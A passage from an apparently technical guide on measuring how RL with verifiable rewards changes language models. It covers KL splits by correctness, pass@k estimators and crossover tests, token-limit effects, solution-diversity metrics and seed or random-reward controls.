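3. Averaged over the checkpoint's correct responses, the log-ratio is log(p / p₀) + KL(π_t⁺ ‖ π₀⁺).
4. For incorrect responses, the average is log[(1 − p) / (1 − p₀)] + KL(π_t⁻ ‖ π₀⁻).
5. Weighting the averages by p and 1 − p and adding them gives the split:

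KL(π_t ‖ π₀) = KL(p ‖ p₀) + p × KL(π_t⁺ ‖ π₀⁺) + (1 − p) × KL(π_t⁻ ‖ π₀⁻)

where KL(p ‖ p₀) = p log(p / p₀) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p) / (1 − p₀)].

If the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, the last two terms measure drift that doesn't affect the reward. Both are zero if training preserves the base model's relative probabilities among correct responses and among incorrect ones. The divergence then equals the success-rate term, which is the smallest divergence from the base model that any policy with that success rate can have.

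Dymetman compares two policies on the earlier five-response example, in which the base model is right half the time. The balanced policy keeps the base model's proportions among the three correct responses. The concentrated policy gives one of them a probability of 88%. The split of each policy's divergence is as follows:

| | Balanced | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93% | 98% |
| Success-rate term | 0.440 | 0.595 |
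| Drift among correct responses | 0 | 0.628 |
| Drift among incorrect responses | 0.001 | 0 |
| Total KL (nats) | 0.441 | 1.223 |

If these were the only options, the KL-regularised objective would favour the concentrated policy for any β below 0.064, including the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, because that policy's extra 5 points of accuracy would outweigh its larger KL penalty. Dymetman argues that real training faces this kind of trade-off because a network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. A KL penalty can therefore fail to prevent drift even when the optimiser works perfectly.

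*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits base-sampled KL the same way, with p₀ as the weight instead of p. It proposes penalising only the change among correct responses, KL(π₀⁺ ‖ π_t⁺). An ordinary KL penalty also pulls the success rate back towards the base model's, so its optimum stays below 100% accuracy whenever the base model makes mistakes. The narrower penalty does not pull the success rate back, and in the paper's experiments it gave a better balance between learning new tasks and retaining old abilities.

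### How large each part can be

Raising accuracy on a prompt from 40% to 80% requires 0.33 nats of divergence, and raising it to 100% requires 0.92. If the total divergence on such a prompt is 5 nats, more than 4 nats are drift unrelated to the reward.

Most of that drift may come from changes in wording rather than method. The divergence among correct responses can be split again, into changes in each method's share and changes in wording within methods. In the earlier example, where the common method grew from 75% to 96% of correct responses, the change in shares adds only 0.16 nats before weighting by p. Even losing the rarer method completely would add only 0.29. A small change in style over several hundred tokens can easily exceed that, so a loss of methods can be hard to see in the total.

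The incorrect term can also arise from two opposite changes, both of which increase the KL divergence. The simple model of self-reinforcement predicts that wrong answers become more equally likely. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) describes the opposite case, where wrong answers concentrate on one mistake that the base model already favoured. In its theory, training can sharpen the base model's distribution as well as reward correct answers, and sharpening amplifies a dominant mistake.

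The success-rate term doesn't prove that the model learned from the reward. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that had a maths instruction but random tokens instead of a question. Accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. With random rewards, every response has the same expected reward, so all of the divergence is reward-irrelevant, including the part due to higher accuracy.

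### Estimating the split from labelled rollouts

The estimate needs samples from both models, taken at temperature 1:

1. For each prompt, sample responses from the base model and the checkpoint, and use the checker to estimate p₀ and p.
2. Score each checkpoint response under both models with the same engine, and compute k1.
3. Average k1 separately over correct and incorrect responses.
4. Subtract log(p / p₀) from the correct average and log[(1 − p) / (1 − p₀)] from the incorrect one.
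5. Weight the results by p and 1 − p, then average each term over prompts.

Suppose accuracy on a prompt rises from 40% to 80%, and k1 averages 6 nats for correct responses and 5 for incorrect ones. The total KL is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8 nats, of which 0.33 comes from the change in success rate, 4.25 from drift among correct responses and 1.22 from drift among incorrect ones.

Step 3 requires k1. Averaging k3 over correct responses alone is biased, because r no longer averages to 1 within that group. In this example r averages 0.5, so the k3 estimate would be 0.5 nats too low. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator has a similar problem, because it averages over next tokens that may lead to wrong answers. It still works for the total KL, and subtracting the success-rate term then gives a less noisy estimate of total drift.

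Rare outcomes make the separate terms unreliable. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 256 samples have an 8% chance of containing no correct response, which leaves log(p / p₀) undefined. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* excludes prompts without a correct base-model sample from its penalty. Excluding them is also reasonable for measurement, but it removes the hardest problems from the results, so it is important to report how many prompts were excluded.

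At a success rate of 98%, 256 rollouts contain about five incorrect ones. If k1 has a standard deviation of 5 nats among them, the estimated divergence among incorrect responses has a standard error of 2.2 nats. Multiplying by 1 − p, which is 0.02, reduces that error to 0.04 nats. The weighted term is therefore usable even when there are too few incorrect responses to support a claim about how they changed.

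Small samples also make the success-rate term too large on average. With 16 responses from each model and no real change in accuracy, the term averages about 0.06 nats, compared with 0.004 for 256 responses. Pooling prompts gives larger samples but can hide real changes. If accuracy rises from 10% to 90% on one prompt and falls from 90% to 10% on another, the pooled rate stays at 50% and the term is zero, although its true average is 1.76 nats. If the reward has more than two levels, the split needs a separate group for each level.

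### Distance and forgetting

Distance from the base model may also predict damage to other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, even without a KL penalty.

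Base-sampled KL, measured on the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. A curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting across the language models. In a small image-classification task, where Shenfeld and colleagues could train many models to convergence, base-sampled KL accounted for 96% of the variance. Checkpoint-sampled KL accounted for 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58%.

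The image task also includes choices that don't affect the reward. The model labels a handwritten digit as even or odd by answering with a digit, and any even digit is a correct label for an even one. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the base model's choices caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This supports the view that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm. It also suggests that reinforcement learning did not reach the closest correct policy.

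That fits poorly with the paper's theorem that policy gradient training converges to the closest fully correct policy the model can represent. If the model can represent any distribution, this is the zero-drift policy. In the earlier analysis of self-reinforcement, however, ordinary gradient steps on logits favour whichever solution is already ahead. The theorem relies on a convex family of policies and on alternating projections that find the closest policy at each stage, but ordinary updates to a network's weights need not follow that path. The experiments show only that reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning does, not that it has no drift.

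*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between distance and forgetting. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between base-sampled KL and the loss on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain only about 27% of the variance. In a comparison of two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting. The KL estimates used only 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation. A rising KL curve is a good reason to test a checkpoint's other abilities, but it can't replace those tests.

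### Equal distances, different solutions

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the base model, but not in which direction or which solutions lost probability. For example, if the base model gives correct solutions a and b 20% probability each and a wrong answer 60%, the KL divergence alone doesn't show whether a or b has become less likely.

| | a | b | Wrong answer | Accuracy | KL from base | Log-ratio of a to b |
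|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0.44 | +1.10 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 0.44 | −1.10 |

The two checkpoints have the same accuracy, entropy and distance from the base model in both directions of KL, and every term of the split is also equal. Yet one assigns a higher likelihood to a and the other to b, and they are as far from each other as from the base model. Scoring a and b at each checkpoint reveals the difference.

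## Running pass@k sweeps

A pass@k sweep measures the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, for many values of k from 1 up to hundreds or thousands. At k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. At large k, it depends mainly on the hardest problems, because the policy finds at least one correct answer to nearly all the others. Repeating the sweep at several checkpoints shows whether, given many attempts, the policy solves more or fewer of the hard problems as training proceeds.

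### The unbiased estimator

The obvious estimate puts the observed share of correct responses in place of p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, but it is too low on average. The standard estimator is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of responses, c is the number of correct ones, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain no correct one. Each set is as good as a fresh draw of k responses, so the average over all of them is right on average.

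Suppose 2 of 10 responses are correct and k = 5. Of the 252 possible sets of five, 56 contain no correct response, so the standard estimator gives 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Treating the observed 20% as the true success rate gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 instead, but this method is too low on average because the number of correct responses varies between batches of ten. If the true success rate is 20%, the true pass@5 is 0.67. Averaged over many batches, the standard estimator gives 0.67, while the other method gives only 0.59.

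The binomial coefficients get very large, so it is easier to calculate the fraction as the product of (1 − k/i) for every i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, this is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10) = 0.22. If fewer than k responses are incorrect, the estimate is 1.

A single batch of n responses gives a pass@k estimate for every k up to n. Estimates at neighbouring values of k use the same responses, so their errors are almost perfectly correlated. At k = n, the only subset to draw is the whole batch, so the estimate is 1 if any response is correct and 0 otherwise.

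### Success rates below 1/n

If none of n responses is correct, the success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3/n. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) compares two problems with success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. In a batch of 256 responses, the first has no correct response 77% of the time and the second 99.7% of the time, so they usually look the same. With 4,096 responses, the chance of at least one correct response is 98% for the first and only 4% for the second.

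Statistical modelling cannot recover the missing information. Yang fitted models to 256 responses per problem and recorded the models' predictions before sampling more. The models accurately located the changes near k = 256. At k = 4,096, their best estimates had the wrong sign for two of five trained policies, although the very wide uncertainty intervals contained the true results. Claims about a given k need at least k samples per problem.

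### The procedure

1. Choose the problems and use the same ones at every checkpoint.
2. Fix the prompt, temperature and top-p.
3. Set a token limit high enough for the base model to finish nearly all its responses, and record how many responses each checkpoint fails to finish.
4. Draw n responses per problem from the base model and from each checkpoint, with n at least as large as the largest k of interest.
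5. For each problem and each k, subtract the base model's estimate from the checkpoint's, then average the differences over problems.

Worked examples in the prompt are easy to get wrong in step 2. Base models often need them to produce a readable answer, but the examples can also teach the model more than how to format one. Responses sampled at temperature 0.6, which is common in pass@k studies, can't be reused for KL estimates, which need temperature 1.

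The variance of the average difference has two sources: training changes results more on some problems than on others, and the estimate for each problem is noisy. Sampling more responses per problem reduces only the noise, while adding problems reduces both. In one of Yang's simulations, a comparison using about a million responses detected a real loss 88% of the time with 4,000 problems and 128 responses per problem from each model, but only 49% of the time with 1,000 problems and 512 responses per problem from each model.

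Deep sampling is necessary only for hard problems. For a sweep up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 problems, Yang first drew 256 responses per problem from every model. Yang then drew another 4,096 per model only for the 700 problems on which at least one model had eight or fewer correct responses. Every model was practically certain to solve the other 2,300 at k above 256. This design needs about 3.6 million responses per model instead of 12.3 million.

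### Base models overtake

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began a long dispute. It compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95, a limit of 16,384 tokens and no worked examples. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. A 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points on the Minerva benchmark at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded, partly from their perplexity test, that RLVR makes the base model's existing solutions easier to sample but does not add new ones.

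With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the responses that reached the right answer on AIME 2024 problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid derivation for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that luck does not explain most of the base model's successes that take many attempts. Guessing is also much less of a concern in code, where a program has to pass every test.

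In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues counted which problems each model could solve with 1,024 to 16,384 samples, depending on the benchmark.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
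| OLMo-2-1B (maths only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses outnumbered gains in every row, but chance also produces both, since one model's samples may include a correct response to a very hard problem when the other's don't. If gains and losses were equally likely, the splits for ProRL and Skywork would be almost impossible, while those for Phi-4 and OLMo could be due to chance. Some of the striking percentages are also based on few problems. On AIME 2024, the base model reached 93.3% at k = 8,192 and ProRL reached 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

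### Replies to the first results

Wen and colleagues attributed the base model's extra successes to the metric. They argued that pass@k counts right answers with wrong reasoning, and that RLVR looks better when a response counts only if its reasoning is also correct. Their explanation would hold if most of those extra successes were lucky, but the hand checks make that doubtful.

Liu and colleagues, who trained ProRL, blamed short training and a narrow choice of tasks. They argued that a long run over varied domains does expand what a model can solve. The counts in the table cast doubt on this argument because they include ProRL itself. Liu and colleagues expected the largest expansion outside mathematics, but version 2 gained 39 problems there and lost 113.

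The starting model may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO to its pretraining checkpoints, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning restricts exploration, and that sharpening appears only when reinforcement learning follows it. That conclusion is too strong, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had no supervised fine-tuning before RLVR, yet their base models overtook them. A sweep that stops at k = 32 would also miss many of the crossings in other studies.

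Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, tried to reconcile the two sides with a two-stage account of training. Early on, the policy mostly samples a familiar good option and some bad ones. The familiar option gains probability while a rare, better option hardly changes, so the range of solvable problems shrinks. Later, the familiar option stops gaining probability. The policy occasionally samples the rare option, which earns above-average reward and becomes more likely, until the familiar option's reward is below average and its probability starts to fall.

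Their formula for the expected change in a logit is equivalent to the earlier self-reinforcement law, p(r − V), which shows when the second stage can occur. If the familiar option succeeds 80% of the time and the rare one always succeeds, the rare one keeps an advantage of about 0.2 after the familiar one has taken over. If both always succeed, V approaches 1 and the rare option's advantage disappears too. Longer training can therefore recover a better solution, but this mechanism gives no reason to expect it to recover an equally good one. Yao and colleagues propose training only on responses with negative advantages, and report that this preserves most of the base model's diversity while achieving competitive accuracy.

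### A proper test for a crossover

Both sides had treated the crossing curves as established facts. Chen Yang tested whether they were. A crossover is a claim about two places on the curve, since the trained model has to be ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Separate error bars at each k cannot establish this, so Yang built a confidence band for the whole difference curve:

1. Calculate each problem's difference between the trained and base models at every k, then the average curve and its standard error.
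2. Draw one random number per problem from a normal distribution, and multiply that problem's deviations from the average by it at every k.
3. Add up the results over problems to get one simulated error curve, and repeat this 4,000 times.
4. Find the number of standard errors that contains the entire simulated curve 95% of the time, and draw the band that far above and below the average.
5. Accept a crossover only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

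Using one random number per problem, instead of one per point, preserves the strong correlation between results at neighbouring values of k. In a simulation based on ProRL, a test that used these shared random numbers detected a real loss about twice as often as a standard correction that ignores the correlation.

Yang first applied the test to nine public checkpoints at token limits of 3,000 to 16,000. Half of the 1,000 problems came from MATH500 and half from the training data of DeepScaleR, one of the nine models. Four of the checkpoints were SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used as main evidence. All four visibly fell behind their base models between k = 25 and k = 74, but only the one based on Qwen2.5-7B met the criterion. Its upper band dropped below zero at k = 114, by less than 0.1 percentage points. None of the nine results survived a correction for testing several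 models.

Many of the published crossings may still be real, but the samples were too small to prove it. In simulations with a loss like the one estimated for ProRL at 16,000 tokens, a test of 1,000 problems with 256 responses each detected the loss only 21% of the time. Raising the detection rate to 80% would take about 8,000 problems.

A second benchmark gave clearer results. It had 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set. Each model generated 128 responses per problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

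| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Supported crossover | Range for the first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes | k = 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes | k = 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No | After k = 33, if at all |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No | After k = 5, if at all |

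So crossovers happen in some models, including after ProRL's long training, but not in all. The larger models differ from the smaller ones in data and training method as well as size, so size may not explain their different results. Skywork's result is also compatible with a small loss that the test could not detect.

### Token limits

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Base models often write longer or less disciplined responses than their trained versions, so a low limit affects them more. Yang evaluated DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits.

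| Token limit | Base responses cut off | DeepScaleR responses cut off | Difference at k = 1 | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | Visible, but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | Supported |

About three fifths of the lead at 8,000 tokens disappeared once both models had enough tokens to finish. The low limit had also hidden the crossover, because the base model got no credit for problems it needed more tokens to solve.

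Token limits can distort the comparison in the other direction. On code problems with an 8,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL were ahead of their base model at k = 1 and had no supported crossover. With a 2,000-token limit, 61–82% of their responses hit the limit, compared with 50% of the base model's, and both trained models fell significantly behind at every k up to 64. In another case, a 1.5-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model stayed far ahead at every k, but 78% of its base model's responses never finished.

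Response length may change during training, so a fixed length limit can cut off more responses at some checkpoints than at others and create a bend in the pass@k curve. Plotting the share of unfinished responses beside the curve shows where this happens, and repeating the sweep with a higher limit at two or three checkpoints tests whether the limit caused the bend.

### Problems locked onto a wrong answer

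At k = n, the difference in pass@k between two models depends only on how many problems each solved that the other didn't. Of the 1,060 competition problems, 33 had a correct response only from the base model and 12 only from DeepScaleR, so DeepScaleR solved 21 fewer problems, a difference of −2.0 points. For ProRL, the counts were 33 and 11. Yang calls the problems that only the base model solved "locked". They make up about 2–3% of all problems across the pairs of models whose pass@k curves cross.

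Removing the locked problems made every crossover disappear. This is mostly to be expected, because removing every problem that only the base model solved leaves only gains at k = n. Some problems are also counted as locked by chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will fail all 128 about 37% of the time.

The responses provide better evidence. More than 99% of the responses to locked problems finished normally with a readable answer, and a check found no correct answers that the grader had missed. The trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. The most common wrong answer made up 51–58% of responses on the competition problems and 88% in an earlier ProRL evaluation, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that were not locked. In half of the cases, this answer was also the base model's most common mistake. When Yang drew 4,352 responses to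 each of the 22 locked problems from the earlier evaluation, 13 still had no correct response.

The trained model also usually failed when given a good start. Yang took nine persistently locked problems and gave ProRL the first part of a correct derivation by the base model. ProRL never recovered with 128 tokens or fewer, and it recovered in 2% of attempts with 2,048 tokens and 17% with 4,096. On one geometry problem, it wrote that two regions overlap, which is the key to the right answer, but then rejected the idea. In Countdown, by contrast, a few opening words were often enough to recover a lost solution.

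Locking explains how accuracy on hard problems can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, so pass@256 is 92% on both. Training raises one success rate to 10% and lowers the other to 0.01%. Average accuracy rises from 1% to 5%, but average pass@256 falls to 51%, because pass@256 rises only to about 100% on the first problem and drops to about 3% on the second.

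Training can affect equally hard problems very differently. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL succeeded in 105 attempts at one problem and in none at the other. When Yang split the responses into two halves, both halves agreed, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference. A plot of average accuracy by difficulty would hide it.

Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in five ways and ran the sweep to k = 4,096 on 3,000 new problems. Four runs used GRPO, with different group sizes or a weaker KL penalty, and one used supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions. The GRPO models all fell behind the base model between k = 178 and k = 234, and at k = 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems. The band confirmed the crossover for only one of them, and at the largest k all four bands included zero. The fine-tuned model gained less at k =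 1 but never fell behind, and it finished 24 problems ahead with its whole band above zero. However, it had the advantage of training on correct derivations that it had not written itself.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A token limit also affects what a gain in pass@1 means. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models with the reasoning models they were trained from, using eight responses from each model per physics or mathematics problem. It divides the change in accuracy into finishing more responses within the limit, being right more often in finished responses, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight responses.

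The first two parts are simple to calculate. Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its responses and gets 50% of those right, for an accuracy of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for an accuracy of 49.5%. The finishing part is the change in the finishing rate times the trained model's accuracy on finished responses, 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5 points. The reliability part is the base model's finishing rate times the change in accuracy on finished responses, 0.60 × 0.05 = 3 points.

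The third part, reach, is the trained model's accuracy on problems where the base model finished all eight responses and got every one wrong, minus the base model's accuracy on problems that the trained model failed in the same way. The subtraction tends to cancel lucky successes on both sides. The full calculation measures the other two parts on the remaining problems, so nothing counts twice.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the combined size of the finishing and reliability changes. On the problems where the base model trailed at 4,000 tokens, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 68% for the trained models. With a 64,000-token limit, the base model's accuracy on those problems rose to 80%. In 16 of the 20 cases, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics responses at the limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average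 of 3.2 points, while finishing barely changed.

Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Shan Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem and found that only five reflected real differences in physics. In one group of 121 such cases, the base model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. Eight samples are enough to measure accuracy but too few to conclude that a model cannot solve a problem.

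### Agents that use tools

An agent's success depends on how many steps it can take as well as how many times it can try. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures pass@(k, T), where T is the maximum number of interactions with the environment in each attempt. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the director and then use the name in a second search. With T = 1, it can't do both searches in the same attempt, however large k is.

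Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer questions with a search tool, one through GRPO and the other through supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches.

| Task | Base model | Fine-tuned | GRPO | Only GRPO, not base | Only base, not GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
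| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last task, GRPO and the base model were about equal at small k, and GRPO pulled ahead as k grew. This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can expand an agent's abilities when a task requires combining several steps.

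The evidence for that is still thin. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. The two search tasks together give 10 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The evidence for a difference between training methods is stronger, because on the last task GRPO solved nine problems that the fine-tuned model did not, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that GRPO did not. Shan Yang's physics results also suggest caution, since the base model might solve several of the newly solved problems if it had a few hundred more attempts.

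### Measuring variety among correct answers

Pass@k depends only on a problem's total success rate. If a policy solves a problem 80% of the time, its pass@k curve is the same whether its correct responses are split evenly between two methods or 99% of them use one method. A sweep therefore cannot detect drift among correct solutions, however large k is. It can show a loss of variety only when that loss also lowers the success rate on some problems.

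Counting the distinct correct solutions in k responses doesn't isolate variety, because the count also rises with accuracy. Suppose a policy has a success rate of 20%, split evenly between two methods. Eight responses contain 1.14 distinct correct methods on average. If training raises the success rate to 90% but gives one method 90% of the correct responses, the average rises to 1.53, even though the policy has become much less varied.

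d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this with a measure called pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different kinds of solution:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct responses that use solution type c. In the example above, PCMD falls from 0.50 to 0.18. The total success rate does not appear in the formula. The value 1/(1 − PCMD) is an effective number of solution types, which falls from 2 to 1.2.

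An unbiased estimate of PCMD is the fraction of pairs of correct responses that differ in type. If ten correct responses split into groups of six, three and one, there are 45 pairs, of which 15 + 3 = 18 match, so the estimate is 1 − 18/45 = 0.60. The estimate needs at least two correct responses, so it is undefined for problems that a checkpoint almost never solves. As accuracy rises, more problems qualify, which can change the average even if PCMD stays the same on each problem. It is safer to compare checkpoints only on problems that qualify at both.

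Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five tasks, each with 384 training problems and 128 test problems. Its checker defines the solution types as follows:

| Task | What makes two correct answers different |
|---|---|
| Graph colouring | A different assignment of colours |
| Countdown | A different calculation, ignoring the order of sums and products |
| Python factors | A function that returns different factors for the same inputs |
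| Equation solving | A different sequence of intermediate equations |
| Meal planning | A different set of ingredients |

PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 before-and-after comparisons described earlier. d'Aliberti and colleagues also measured seven leading commercial and open models, which answered 99% of questions correctly on the first three difficulty levels but had an average PCMD of only 0.23. Among models with under 2 billion parameters, the most varied had a PCMD of 0.57, although it answered only 27% of its problems. Pass@k would rank the leading models far higher and would not show that they are less varied.

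The result depends on which solutions count as different. When d'Aliberti and colleagues merged similar solution types, most of their findings held, but the Python results changed more than the others. The tasks ask for an answer without written reasoning, so they do not measure variety in derivations. PCMD, like entropy, stays the same when two solution types swap shares, so identifying which one gained still requires the counts for each type or the pair log-ratios from a panel.

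ModeBench also tests whether a model must lose variety to gain accuracy. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one correct example of each solution type the model found during training, then kept training on the stored examples with equal weight. This improved both accuracy and variety on the five tasks together. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way had a pass@8 90% higher than the same model trained with Dr. GRPO, and 1.9 times as many effective solution types. The method preserves only types that the model has found at least once.

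## Separating drift from learning

Learning to answer correctly changes the probabilities of solutions even without drift. The pair log-ratio separates drift from learning, but it does not show what caused the drift. Finding the cause requires control runs, which repeat the training with one thing changed.

### Four ways to reach 80%

Suppose a policy has four possible responses to a problem. A and B are correct, and C and D are wrong. Training raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, and the table compares four policies that could result. Entropy, checkpoint-sampled KL and the log-ratios are in nats.

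| Policy | A | B | C | D | Pass@1 | Entropy | KL from start | Log-ratio A to B | Log-ratio C to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.366 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.194 | 0.335 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift towards A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.940 | 0.588 | +1.95 | 0 |
| Drift towards B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.940 | 0.588 | −1.95 | 0 |
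| Drift among wrong answers | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1.095 | 0.434 | 0 | +2.94 |

All four trained policies have the same pass@k at every k. Learning alone lowers entropy by 0.17 nats, so a fall in entropy is not in itself a sign of drift. Drift changes entropy and KL further, but their values are the same whether the policy drifts towards A or B.

Accuracy, entropy and KL can also fail to distinguish drift among correct answers from drift among wrong ones. A policy with probabilities of 0.595, 0.205, 0.1 and 0.1 matches the last row on all three to within 0.001, yet all of its drift is between A and B. Splitting the KL by correctness would distinguish these two policies, but only the log-ratios also show the direction of the drift.

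Averaging the likelihoods also hides the drift. With learning only, A and B each gain 0.69 nats. With drift towards A, A gains 1.25 nats and B loses 0.69, so their average still rises by 0.28. The average for the wrong answers falls by 1.10 nats in both cases. A plot of the two averages would show correct solutions gaining and wrong ones losing in either case, even though B loses half its probability when there is drift.

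Averaging log-ratios over problems can fail in the same way. If half the problems drift towards A and half towards B, the mean drift is zero even though every pair has moved by 1.95 nats. The typical size of the drift is therefore worth reporting alongside its mean. One way to estimate it is to square each pair's drift, average the squares, subtract the variance due to scoring noise and take the square root.

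### Repeating the run with new seeds

Repeating a training recipe with a different random seed shows how much of the drift comes from the recipe and how much from chance. The seed determines which rollouts the policy samples, and often the order of the prompts and the starting values of any added weights. Changing only the sampling seed isolates the noise caused by small groups of rollouts, while changing the prompt order as well adds variation in how prompts interfere with one another.

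Self-reinforcement should make the same solution win in every run, while under pure sampling noise the winner should vary. In a simulation from *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* with three correct responses, the winner also depended on the starting point. A response that started ahead won, but the winner was arbitrary when all three started equal.

Pairs that start equal therefore cannot be used to distinguish self-reinforcement from pure noise, because both predict an arbitrary winner. Very unequal pairs are not much more useful. If a solution starts with 90% of a pair's probability, it would win ten out of ten runs 35% of the time through noise alone. If it starts with 75%, it would do so 6% of the time, so ten wins out of ten would be reasonable evidence of self-reinforcement. Five wins out of five would not be enough, because noise alone would produce them 24% of the time.

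The same paper's comparison of training to Pólya's urn is misleading. In the classical urn, each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour, and each colour's expected share stays constant, as it would under pure sampling noise. Self-reinforcement, by contrast, raises the expected share of the outcome that is already most common.

Differences between seeds can be larger than the effect a study is trying to measure. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards and measured how strongly its behaviour depended on its reasoning. The scores were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with an accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with a faithfulness reward. Each score was statistically significant within its own run, but the sign of the accuracy-reward score changed between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with only the seed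 changed, and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually reflect. A bootstrap over problems from a single run does not capture this variation.

### Rewards unrelated to correctness

Another control assigns rewards at random. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each response a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward depended on the right answer.

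When rewards are coin flips, any change in relative probabilities is drift. Much of the drift in this run was a shift toward reasoning by writing Python code, which the model had no way to run. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% before training to 95.6% after, an increase of about 2.5 nats in log-odds. About 61% of responses with code were correct, compared with roughly a third or fewer of those without it.

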